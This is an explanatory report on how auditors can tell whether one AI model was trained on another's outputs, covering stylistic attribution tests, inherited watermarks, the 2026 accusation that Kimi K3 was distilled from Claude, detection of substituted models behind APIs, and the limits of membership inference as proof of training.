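1. Send the same prompts, usually 200, to the suspect model and to every candidate teacher.
2. Label the parts of speech in the first 2,000 characters of each answer, and count all sequences of three, four or five labels.
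3. Average each candidate's counts over all prompts to get its profile.
4. Discard the 15% of sequences whose frequency differs least between candidates.
5. Measure the distance between each of the suspect's answers and each profile. The distance is 0 if the sequences occur in the same proportions and 1 if there are none in common.
6. Compare these distances with those between the other candidates' answers and the same profile.
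7. Name the candidate with the lowest score if it leads the next one by at least a threshold τ. Otherwise abstain.

The score of candidate T for suspect S over N prompts is

Z(S, T) = (1/N) Σ [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T),

where δᵢ is the suspect's distance on prompt i, μᵢ is the other candidates' average distance on that prompt, and σ is the spread of their distances over all prompts. The following invented figures are averages over the prompts.

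| Candidate | Suspect's distance | Other candidates' distance | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The suspect's answers are closest to A's profile, but so are most models' answers, because A writes in an ordinary style. B's style is unusual, and the suspect comes much closer to it than the other candidates do, so B gets the lowest score.

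Many of the patterns are layout choices or stock phrases. Llama-3.3-70B puts headings such as "## Step 1" above the parts of a solution, Qwen-3-8B often writes "let me", and gpt-oss-120B leaves out subjects and articles. One older Llama model wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers.

### Twelve descendants of DeepSeek-R1

A company rarely releases a model straight after distillation. To see whether the teacher's style survives further training, Jang and colleagues tested twelve public models that various groups had built from two of DeepSeek's R1 students. Ten had learned from rewards for good results or from playing against themselves. Only the other two had been trained on more of R1's answers. There were ten candidate teachers, and the table shows how many of the twelve models each test assigned to R1.

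| Test | Mathematics (OpenMathInstruct) | Mathematics (s1) | Conversation (OASST1) | Conversation (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| A chatbot as judge (Solar Pro 4) | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Token probabilities, reference model from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Token probabilities, reference model already distilled | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

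SCOUT assigned every model correctly. With only five randomly chosen prompts, it still assigned an average of 10.7 models correctly on OpenMathInstruct and 11.7 on Dolly.

For mathematics, the probability-based test from the previous section worked only with a reference model from before the distillation. For conversation, it didn't work even with such a reference. This may be because the reference was a specialised mathematics model, so learning to converse from any source would have made several candidates' answers more probable.

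As with the seven public models in the previous section, always naming R1 would have done just as well. The only comparison was with the two Qwen models that DeepSeek had started from. SCOUT ranked another candidate above R1 for both, which Jang and colleagues count as correct. But they didn't use the abstention rule here, so an auditor would have named another model as the teacher, probably wrongly.

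### When the teacher is not among the candidates

Jang and colleagues tested abstention on 38 small students of their own, half trained on mathematics and half on conversation. The set-up followed the experiments in the previous section, with the same three teachers. They tested each student once with its teacher in the pool and once without. They set the threshold using students built on other base models, and counted a teacher as detected only if the results from both prompt sets for the subject pointed to it.

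| Test | Mathematics: teacher detected | Mathematics: wrong teacher named after removal | Conversation: teacher detected | Conversation: wrong teacher named after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 14 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A chatbot as judge (Solar Pro 4) | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Token probabilities | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

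An auditor may not have any known students of the suspected teacher to set the threshold with. When Jang and colleagues set the threshold without such students, the probability-based test named a wrong teacher for 10 of the 19 mathematics students and 12 of the 19 conversation students. SCOUT still named no wrong teachers, partly because the two prompt sets had to agree, but its correct decisions on individual mathematics prompt sets fell from 74 to 58 out of 76.

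With 19 students per subject, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 15%. The innocent cases were also all students of a model missing from the pool. A company's model might instead have learned from human text, several models, or web pages full of chatbot answers, and these experiments did not measure the false positive rate for such models.

### Close relatives

SCOUT did much worse when the candidate pool contained other students of the same teacher. With the original ten candidates, it assigned all seven of the R1 students in this experiment to R1. When Jang and colleagues added the other six students to the pool for each test, SCOUT picked R1 for only one of the seven. The probability-based test, with the right reference model, still picked R1 for six.

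The comparison between candidates causes part of the problem. R1's students write like R1, so adding them lowers the other candidates' average distance from R1's profile, and the suspect's closeness to R1 stands out less. But a version of SCOUT without this comparison also fell to one in seven, presumably because the students resemble one another more than they resemble R1.

An auditor using text alone should therefore name a model family at most, not a specific model. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), which uses a different method, supports attribution at that level. It assigned two students of a GPT model to the GPT family, although one had started from a Qwen model and the other from a Llama model. Jang and colleagues warn that successive releases of one model may be too similar to tell apart. So if an auditor names a specific model, the company could have used an older version of it, or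 a third party's model trained on its outputs.

There is also no established rule for choosing the candidate models. Including every plausible model brings in closely related ones, while a short list may omit the true teacher.

More testing is difficult because few public models have a known teacher other than R1. Rawat and colleagues point out that most leading models may already have learned from one another, so a model's true teacher is often unclear.

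### The effect of later training

Some developers publish copies of a model from successive stages of training. Jang and colleagues examined thirteen such series with five different teachers, including GPT-4o, Mixtral and R1. On two sets of mathematics prompts, they measured how much closer each copy was to its known teacher than to the other candidates. This difference grew after distillation in every series and stayed above its original level in all 42 measurements from later stages, so the teacher's style evidently had a lasting effect. But the measurement requires knowing the teacher and having the earlier model, so it doesn't show that an auditor with neither would have identified the teacher.

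Most of the later training in these series used rewards or preferences. Fine-tuning on another model's answers had a very different effect. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned each of 18 students on 800 answers from a second teacher, with separate runs for the two alternative teachers. After 200 answers, SCOUT identified the second teacher in all 36 runs.

The first teacher's traces also became unreadable. In a separate set of 18 runs with 1,000 new answers each, the researchers removed the second teacher from the pool and checked whether the first ranked highest among the remaining three. It did in all 18 runs after 20 new answers, but in only six after all 1,000, the number expected by chance.

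Jang and colleagues also derive a limit for every test that uses only a model's answers. Suppose a model has one of two equally likely training histories, and let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two resulting models give to any set of answers. No such test can have an advantage greater than d in the earlier guessing game. If d is 0.2, even the best test is right at most 60% of the time.

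Abstention therefore doesn't clear a company, because the company may have used the suspected teacher early on and covered the traces with later training, perhaps unintentionally. Jang and colleagues say that an attribution isn't conclusive either, and that auditors should weigh it with independent evidence of where the data came from.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

The owner of a teacher model can prepare better evidence by planting a signal in the model's answers. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence the model's choice between equally suitable words. iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026) gives the example of Claude writing "overcast" instead of "grey". Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can test whether a text contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce.

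A student trained on watermarked text learns some of these preferences. *TextSeal* (2026) reports a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for a watermark in a student, using a test designed for open models. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the student's answers. The teacher's owner draws 999 decoy keys at random, in the same way as the real key, but never uses them in the product. The owner then has the teacher answer 512 prompts under each of the 1,000 keys, and collects the suspected student's answers to a different set of prompts.

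The owner compares the texts by calculating how training on each batch of answers would change the parameters of a small separate model. The owner then removes the kinds of change that ordinary models' text also produces, and ranks the keys by how closely their changes match those from the suspect's answers. The p-value is the share of the 1,000 keys, including the real one, that match at least as well as the real key does.

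Chen and Du calculated their p-values in the same way, but here decoy keys replace independent models. A decoy takes about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, so reaching a p-value of 0.001 is practical.

The error rate also has a firmer basis than SCOUT's, because the owner doesn't have to guess what innocent models look like to set a threshold. A model may write like the teacher for many innocent reasons, but none of them would make it match the real key better than the decoys. If it never learned from watermarked text, the real key is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it will come first about once in a thousand times. A match shows that the suspect learned from text with this watermark, although the text may have reached it indirectly, for example through the web.

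### Detection rates and false alarms

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models of 24 kinds on mathematical reasoning generated by a watermarked teacher model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark's word preferences depended on one preceding token, and 45% when they depended on three. An older text-only test detected 29% and 1%, respectively.

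The results depend heavily on how much watermarked text the student was trained on. In experiments with the three-token watermark and a false positive rate of 1%, detection was no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples had the watermark, and the detection rate exceeded 90% when at least 75% did. An owner will also usually miss the watermark if the prompts are on a different subject from the training data. When the researchers tested student models trained on mathematics with the one-token watermark, they detected all of them using prompts from the training collection but only 1% using general chat prompts.

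For comparison, Chang and colleagues trained 50 students on the same teacher's reasoning without a watermark. The test flagged none of them, even at a threshold of 5%. These controls are especially useful because they had the teacher's style and lacked only the watermark.

However, the guaranteed error rate is an average over randomly drawn keys, and an owner may use only one. Chang and colleagues checked all 1,000 keys against 43 ordinary models, each at three temperatures. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key produced false alarms in 4.3% of cases, but one key in ten had a rate of about 10% or more, and the worst reached 23% to 26%, depending on the watermark setting. Before accusing anyone, the owner should test the real key on models known not to have been trained on the watermarked text.

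Later training affects the watermark much as it affects grammatical style. After reinforcement learning, at least 93% of students were still detectable at a false positive rate of 1%. Further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text reduced detection of the one-token watermark to 1%, although a test with access to the weights still found it in 82% of these students. Rewriting the teacher's text before training also weakens the signal. Chang and colleagues stress that a negative result doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the teacher's text.

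### Other planted signals

Not every planted signal has such a well-founded error rate. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, train the owner's model to express its conclusions in secret sentence structures whenever it answers questions on a chosen subject. The owner asks a suspect M = 100 such questions and counts the answers that use one of the structures. If an innocent model does so with probability at most p₀ per answer, the threshold for a false positive rate α is

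M·p₀ + √((M/2) ln(1/α)).

Sun and colleagues estimated p₀ at 2.95% from unmarked models and chose α = 0.1%, which gives a threshold of 2.95 + 18.58, rounded up to 22 answers out of 100. A student trained on 1,000 examples, only 50 of them on the chosen subject, used the structures in 57 of 100 answers. None of three unmarked models exceeded the threshold. But a company whose own style favours the same structures could have a much higher p₀, and three models are too few to rule this out.

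te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, measured how much the choice of innocent text matters. They built a watermark into a model's weights and could still detect it in 79% to 81% of texts written by distilled students. When they set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate using only the unmarked model's own text, it flagged 4.7% of human texts and 4.1% of texts from another model family in tests with one of the models. After they included four kinds of innocent text in the calibration, the average rates on new texts were between 0.4% and 1.3%. These figures refer to individual texts, not to verdicts on whole models.

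A planted signal can reach even a student that is never trained on the teacher's writing. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scores the student's answers, but the pattern of scores still leaves a detectable mark on the student. In that case, there is no particular reason to expect a comparison of writing styles to identify the teacher.

### Who can use a watermark

Only the teacher's owner can plant a signal in the model, and the owner may be the company making the accusation. To run the test by Chang and colleagues, an independent auditor would need the real key and a teacher that can answer under decoy keys. The auditor should also make sure that the owner chose the key before seeing the suspect's answers, because an owner who tried 1,000 keys would probably find one with a p-value of about 0.001 by chance. Depositing the key with a third party in advance would prevent this.

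Anthropic plans to offer a service for detecting Claude's watermark, according to iClarified. The service could help outsiders check whether Claude wrote a text, but if it is calibrated for Claude's own text, it may miss the much fainter traces in a student model's answers.

The watermark also doesn't cover all of Claude's output. Anthropic's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* lists six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, whose text may not reliably contain the watermark when a user changes the temperature or similar settings. Anthropic only announced the watermark in August 2026, and can't add it to answers Claude has already given. If a company trained a model on Claude's answers from before the watermark, an auditor with access only to text would have to rely on similarities in style.

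## The 2026 accusation that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude

A model owner that has planted no watermark can still search its customer records for signs of distillation. The best-known accusation of 2026, against the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was based on such records. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. Within a week, the White House accused the company of using answers from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to train it. Nobody appears to have published a test that compares K3's outputs with those of several possible teachers.

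### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers. Moonshot allegedly used hundreds of accounts, mainly to collect answers about coding, data analysis and the use of software tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

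On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether there had been enough time between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 to do this.

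The next day, several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless", as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). They said that the government had not justified the accusation, and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright objection could be right even if Moonshot did everything Kratsios said. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration accepts small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but calls distillation theft when a company uses fraudulent accounts, evades access controls or breaks the owner's terms.

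Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. China also rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

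On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about six Chinese companies. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies accuse Moonshot of extracting millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, starting in mid-2025. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the US government's most detailed public account so far of how Chinese developers extract the outputs of American models. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

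The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added over 23 million exchanges, all between May and July, to the company's count for Moonshot. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed some Kimi customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot does not appear to have published a denial.

The accusations concern how Moonshot allegedly obtained and used the answers, not distillation itself, which Shen calls a common industry practice. Anthropic considers distillation legitimate unless a company does it covertly, on a large scale and without the model owner's permission.

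### Queries, copies, training and ability

The statement "Moonshot distilled Claude for K3" combines four claims: that Moonshot queried Claude, that it kept the answers, that it trained K3 on them, and that K3's ability comes from them. Each of the first three could be true without the one that follows it.

| Claim | What Anthropic's account logs can show | What an output test on K3 can show | What would settle it |
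|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot queried Claude | A great deal, if the accounts were Moonshot's | Nothing about who sent the queries | An outsider's check of the logs |
| Moonshot kept the answers | Something, if saved material comes back | Little | Moonshot's stored files |
| Moonshot trained K3 on them | Little, unless the queries concern the training itself | That K3 probably learned from Claude-like text | K3's training data and logs |
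| K3 owes its ability to them | Nothing | Nothing | A second K3 trained without them |

Intelligence, such as an intercepted message or an employee's account, could provide evidence about all four claims. Outsiders can assess it only if the agencies disclose where it came from.

The strongest evidence is for the claim that Moonshot queried Claude. Anthropic says it compared internet addresses, payment and technical details, and the data attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The size of the campaign is harder to establish because resellers pool requests from different customers. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Some accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic assigned a shared account to the wrong company,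 that company's total would change, but the whole accusation would not become false.

Neither of Anthropic's reports includes the logs, so outsiders can't check the counts. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and supports American export controls on chips, and it argues that its findings strengthen the case for them. An independent auditor should therefore ask for a sample of the logs, including some from accounts that Anthropic examined and cleared.

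A model owner's logs don't normally show what happens to an answer after it leaves the owner's servers, but Anthropic describes one case in which they could show that someone kept what the model returned. Claude's interface returns a "thinking signature" in place of the model's reasoning. A customer's program sends the signature back with the next message, and Anthropic's system uses it to look up the reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. If so, the logs would show signatures issued in one session reappearing in another, which could only happen if someone had stored them.

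Anthropic says that Moonshot built a pipeline to extract reasoning from the saved exchanges and train its models on that reasoning, but doesn't explain how it knows this. In another case, SenseTime, also a Chinese company, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so its queries could have revealed the training directly. Anthropic names three versions of Alibaba's Qwen that learned from Claude, but no version of Kimi.

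Anthropic's report also does not support the White House's claim about Fable. It describes Moonshot's campaign as targeting Claude Opus, an older and less capable line of models. The only distillation case in the report that involved Fable concerns a different company, Zhipu. The report covers selected cases, so Anthropic or the government may have further evidence about Fable. But the published account logs show at most that Moonshot collected Opus's answers, not that it trained K3 on Fable.

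### How much of K3's ability came from Claude

According to CyberScoop, the US agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can greatly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Anthropic gives no figures, and the finding shows only that such a gain is possible.

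In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, clearly contributed to K3's performance but explains far from all of it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open model so far, and larger models are usually more capable. Moonshot also says that changes to the architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a former White House official now at OpenAI, who doesn't believe distillation can explain away K3's performance. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, so Ball had no obvious commercial reason to be generous.

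A preliminary, unofficial result on an index that combines many benchmarks placed K3 exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, so there is no sudden jump in ability to explain. Distillation may still have contributed substantially to K3's ability, because the earlier models that set the trend may have depended on it too.

Shen reports that American officials and AI companies have long attributed the rapid progress of Chinese AI to distillation. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If Chinese models fall behind after American companies block the accounts used for distillation, that would support his argument, although tighter chip controls could also cause them to fall behind.

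### The fifteen-day objection

Xian's reply convincingly rebuts the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, because nobody could pretrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in two weeks. Mowshowitz also reports that K3's training cutoff is in early 2026, months before Fable's release. A cutoff usually refers to the pretraining text, so that text is unlikely to include Fable's answers.

Distillation can also happen in the final stage of training, which takes much less time. Small student models in the earlier experiments improved at mathematics after training on about 1,000 of a teacher's answers. Collecting answers can also be quick. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. In the substitution case, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot in ten days. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected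 about 450,000 answers in 15 days.

A company would still need time to clean the answers, train a very large model on them and test the result. Moonshot could have added some of Fable's answers at the end of training, but could hardly have obtained most of K3's ability that way. The timing objection doesn't apply to Opus, which had been available for much longer.

### What an output test of K3 would need

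K3 is an unusually good candidate for a test because Moonshot promised to publish its weights by 27 July. An auditor with the weights could calculate the probability K3 assigns to Claude's answers. Running the model would be expensive, since the weights occupy 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter.

Finding a suitable reference model is harder. K2 is an obvious choice, but if the agencies are right that Moonshot has been collecting Claude's answers since mid-2025, later versions of K2 may also have been trained on them. An older Kimi model would differ from K3 in too many other ways.

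The candidate pool would have to include both Opus and Fable to test the White House's claim. SCOUT, a text-only method, did badly when the pool contained closely related models, so its result could support at most the claim that Kimi K3 was trained on some Claude model. A probability test might distinguish Opus from Fable, but nobody has measured how well it does so. The auditor would also need the false positive rate for models trained in 2026 without Claude's answers, and few developers could prove that their model was trained that way.

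So far, the public evidence from K3's outputs is anecdotal. A security researcher quoted by Mowshowitz found that K3 did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his security tests, which surprised him because K3 codes well. One proposed explanation is that K3 learned from Fable, and Moonshot had few security answers to copy because Fable refuses many such tasks. But Moonshot may instead have included little security material in the training data, and another commenter had seen the same weakness in all open-weight models.

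### Why a model may resemble Claude

A positive result would still have several possible explanations. The web contains a lot of text written by Claude, including published code and shared conversations. A model trained on recent web pages will learn from this text even if its developer tries to filter it out.

Claude's text could also have reached K3 through data vendors. Suppose Moonshot pays a vendor for 10,000 coding dialogues written by experts, and some of the experts paste in Claude's answers to save time. K3 would learn from Claude even though Moonshot had never queried it and believed people had written the dialogues. Other vendors knowingly sell Claude's text. Anthropic says some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to AI companies, and that SenseTime bought such transcripts. An output test can't distinguish a company that bought the answers from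 one that collected them through false accounts.

K3 and Claude may also share an ancestor or be linked through a third model. If Anthropic is right about Qwen, a model trained on Qwen's answers would pick up some of Claude's traits indirectly. Two companies may also independently reward the same features, such as short headings and a summary at the end, because users like them.

Models sometimes identify themselves as another company's model, which people often treat as proof that they were trained on that model's outputs. *Kimi Identifies Itself as Claude When Asked What It Is* describes a shared conversation in which Kimi answered the question "hello, what are you" with "I'm Claude". DeepSeek's R1 has called itself ChatGPT, and Qwen models have made similar mistakes. A model trained on many conversations that begin with "I'm Claude" may give the same answer, whether those conversations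 came from a distillation campaign or from the web.

The user's software can also make a model say it is Claude. In a list of explanations generated for China-US Focus, Claude gave a configuration error or the prompt as the likely cause. Coding programs made for Claude can send a hidden instruction that tells the model it is Claude, and some people connect these programs to other companies' models. An auditor should therefore ask the model to identify itself many times through a plain connection, with no other instructions. Even then, a simpler explanation for "I'm Claude" may be that Claude itself wrote the answer.

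### When Claude answers in Kimi's name

Anthropic's September report alleges that in one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The great majority of the requests went to Opus. According to the report, customers thought Claude's answers came from Kimi, and Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic doesn't say which version of Kimi the customers had chosen.

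Some requests contained material that the senders are unlikely to have knowingly given to an American company. One user, whom Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage data about a single person. An engineer revealed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. These details make it plausible that the requests came from Kimi's customers, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it concluded that the customers then saw Claude's answers. Follow-up messages that respond to Claude's wording would be good evidence of this. Whether customers saw the answers matters because Anthropic describes a different practice at Xiaomi, which replayed its users' conversations to Claude to create training data but apparently didn't show them the answers.

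Substitution can make an output test give the right name for the wrong reason. Suppose an auditor uses SCOUT on Kimi's API. On K3's own answers, Claude and the next candidate have equal scores. On answers by Claude itself, Claude leads by 2. SCOUT averages over prompts, so if the API passes a share q of the prompts to Claude, the lead will be

(1 − q) × 0 + q × 2 = 2q.

With a threshold of 0.3, the auditor will report Claude as K3's teacher once 15% of the prompts (30 out of 200) go to Claude, even if K3 itself learned nothing from Claude.

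The real share of requests that went to Claude is unknown because Anthropic could count only the requests that reached it. If Kimi's customers sent 10 million requests in those ten days, about 3% went to Claude. An auditor with 200 prompts would then receive about six answers from Claude. That is too few to shift the average much, but one of them could easily contain the words "I'm Claude".

The share may also differ greatly between users. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of certain coding programs, such as Claude Code, and relayed some requests from those programs' users to Claude Opus. An auditor who used one of these programs might receive only Claude's answers, while an auditor who connected without one might receive none, and the two would reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

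### Detecting a substituted model

If the weights are public, an auditor can avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers. They can also compare its answers with those from the API to find out whether the company serves the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, collects several answers to each, and calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

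MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are answers from the auditor's copy, y and y′ are answers from the API, k measures how similar two texts are, and E stands for the average. If answers from the same source have an average similarity of 0.30 and answers from different sources 0.22, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.44 = 0.16. If the API serves the same model, the expected result is zero.

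The test typically detected 77% of altered models, including compressed and further fine-tuned ones, with an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A difference doesn't prove that a company used another model, since compressing the advertised one also changes its answers.

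Partial substitution is much harder to detect. The MMD² is proportional to the square of the share of requests that the API sends to another model. If that share is 10%, the MMD² is a hundredth of what it would be with complete substitution, and the auditor needs many more answers to distinguish it from chance. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also found that tests based on text alone struggle with random substitution and other subtle changes, and that token probabilities gave better evidence where they were available. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that few services return token probabilities, but that with them, repeatedly requesting a single token was enough to detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

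The auditor of a closed model has no copy of it to compare answers with. Changes in the answers over time, or differences between the app and the API, may show that more than one model is answering, but not which of them the company trained. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that certifies which model produced an answer, but the company would have to install it.

In this case, Anthropic could provide a more direct check because it owns Claude, the suspected substitute. An auditor could send Kimi 1,000 harmless prompts, each containing a different random string, and ask Anthropic to search its logs for the strings. Twelve matches would show that about 1.2% of the prompts had reached Claude, while no matches would put the share below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. To guard against false reports, the auditor could give Anthropic 2,000 strings, only half of which had been sent to Kimi.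 About half of any invented matches would then be strings that were never sent. Because a company may relay only certain users' requests, the auditor should repeat the check through the programs that Kimi's customers use.

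## The dispute over membership inference as proof of training

An auditor testing Kimi K3 for traces of Claude would need to know how often the test flags models that never learned from Claude. Researchers have argued over the same problem in membership inference, which tests whether a single record was in a model's training data. Like property inference, it began as an attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on classifiers they had trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, where merely being in the data is sensitive. A simple version, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) uses as an illustration, checks whether the model's loss on a record is unusually low. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples,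 so a low loss makes it more likely that the record was one of them.

When newspapers, authors and picture agencies began to sue AI companies, several research groups proposed using membership inference attacks as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the attacks can't provide this evidence for ordinary data and large commercial models, and that better attacks won't help.

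### The argument from the false positive rate

A chatbot may have a very low loss on a newspaper's article simply because the article is full of stock phrases that any model predicts well. To prove that the company trained the chatbot on the article, the newspaper has to show that a model trained without it would rarely have such a low loss on it. The first premise is therefore that proof needs a false positive rate.

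Zhang and colleagues define that rate with a thought experiment. The company has collected a dataset that includes the article x. It tosses a coin, removes x if the coin lands heads, and trains a model f on what it has. The false positive rate is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | the company removed x],

where T is the test result and S the range of results that the newspaper counts as proof. The probability refers to repeated training runs without x.

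The second premise is that measuring this rate requires models trained without the article but otherwise in the same way. Researchers can produce them in a laboratory, where they control the data and the models are small. The third premise is that nobody can produce them for a single closed model. Outsiders know neither the rest of the data nor the exact training procedure, and even someone who knew both would have to retrain large models from scratch. The newspaper therefore can't state its false positive rate, and the company can reply that its model would have predicted the article just as well without training on it.

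The newspaper could test other articles in place of the missing models, but a false positive rate across articles can differ from the rate across models. It would measure the loss on 1,000 articles that the company can't have used, and claim a false positive rate of 1% if ten of them looked like training data. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, models trained without x have a loss of 0 on x half the time and 1 otherwise, but always have a loss of 1 on every other unseen article. A test that flags losses below 0.5 then has a false positive rate of 50% for x, but the rate measured on the other articles is zero. Real models are unlikely to behave like this.

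### Tests that never looked at the model

The comparison articles can also differ from the disputed ones in ways unrelated to training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight collections that researchers had used to evaluate membership inference. For each, they built a "blind" test that used only the texts, without querying a model, and that beat the best published attack.

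| Collection | Measure | Best published attack | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Preprints, all earlier dates against one month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
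| Image captions (LAION-MI) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Book excerpts (BookMIA) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, before and after a cutoff | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Preprints, before and after a cutoff | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |

Dates explain much of this. In WikiMIA, the members are pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 on. Checking only whether a text mentions a date from 2023 or later found 52.3% of the members, and a classifier that used all the words found 94.7%. For the preprints from all earlier dates, the blind test counted a paper as a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. Even papers one month apart differed. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that month, or a label from a conference whose deadline had just passed.

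The captions had a different flaw. The non-member captions were machine translations from other languages, and some characters were much more common in one group than in the other.

Most of the blind tests learned from labelled examples of both groups, which gave them some help, and several of the margins are tiny. Their success still means that good scores on these collections are no evidence that an attack detects training, though it doesn't prove that the published attacks relied on dates or style.

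Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested one attack, Min-K%, more directly. They used Pythia, whose developers had published both the training text and a portion held out of training. Min-K% uses the probabilities of a text's least predictable tokens. On WikiMIA it had an AUC of about 0.7. They then replaced the older Wikipedia pages with held-out ones, and the AUC was again 0.7. When they compared training pages with held-out pages from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. An auditor using this attack would have accused Pythia's developers of training on text they had held out. The early attack on census classifiers had a similar weakness.

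### Matched held-out data

Maini and colleagues proposed a better comparison, called dataset inference. It tests a whole collection at once, so that many weak signals add up. An author who suspects a company would proceed as follows:

1. Collect passages from published work, and unpublished passages of the same kind, such as rejected drafts.
2. Split both groups in half.
3. Calculate 52 membership scores for every passage in the first halves, and fit a linear model that learns which scores separate published from unpublished text.
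4. Apply the linear model to the second halves, and test whether the two groups' average results differ.

Using 1,000 passages, the method detected the training text in all 20 parts of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, with p-values below 0.1. It raised no false alarms when both groups of passages came from held-out text. This is a good result, but a threshold of 0.1 is lenient, and zero false alarms in 20 trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 14%.

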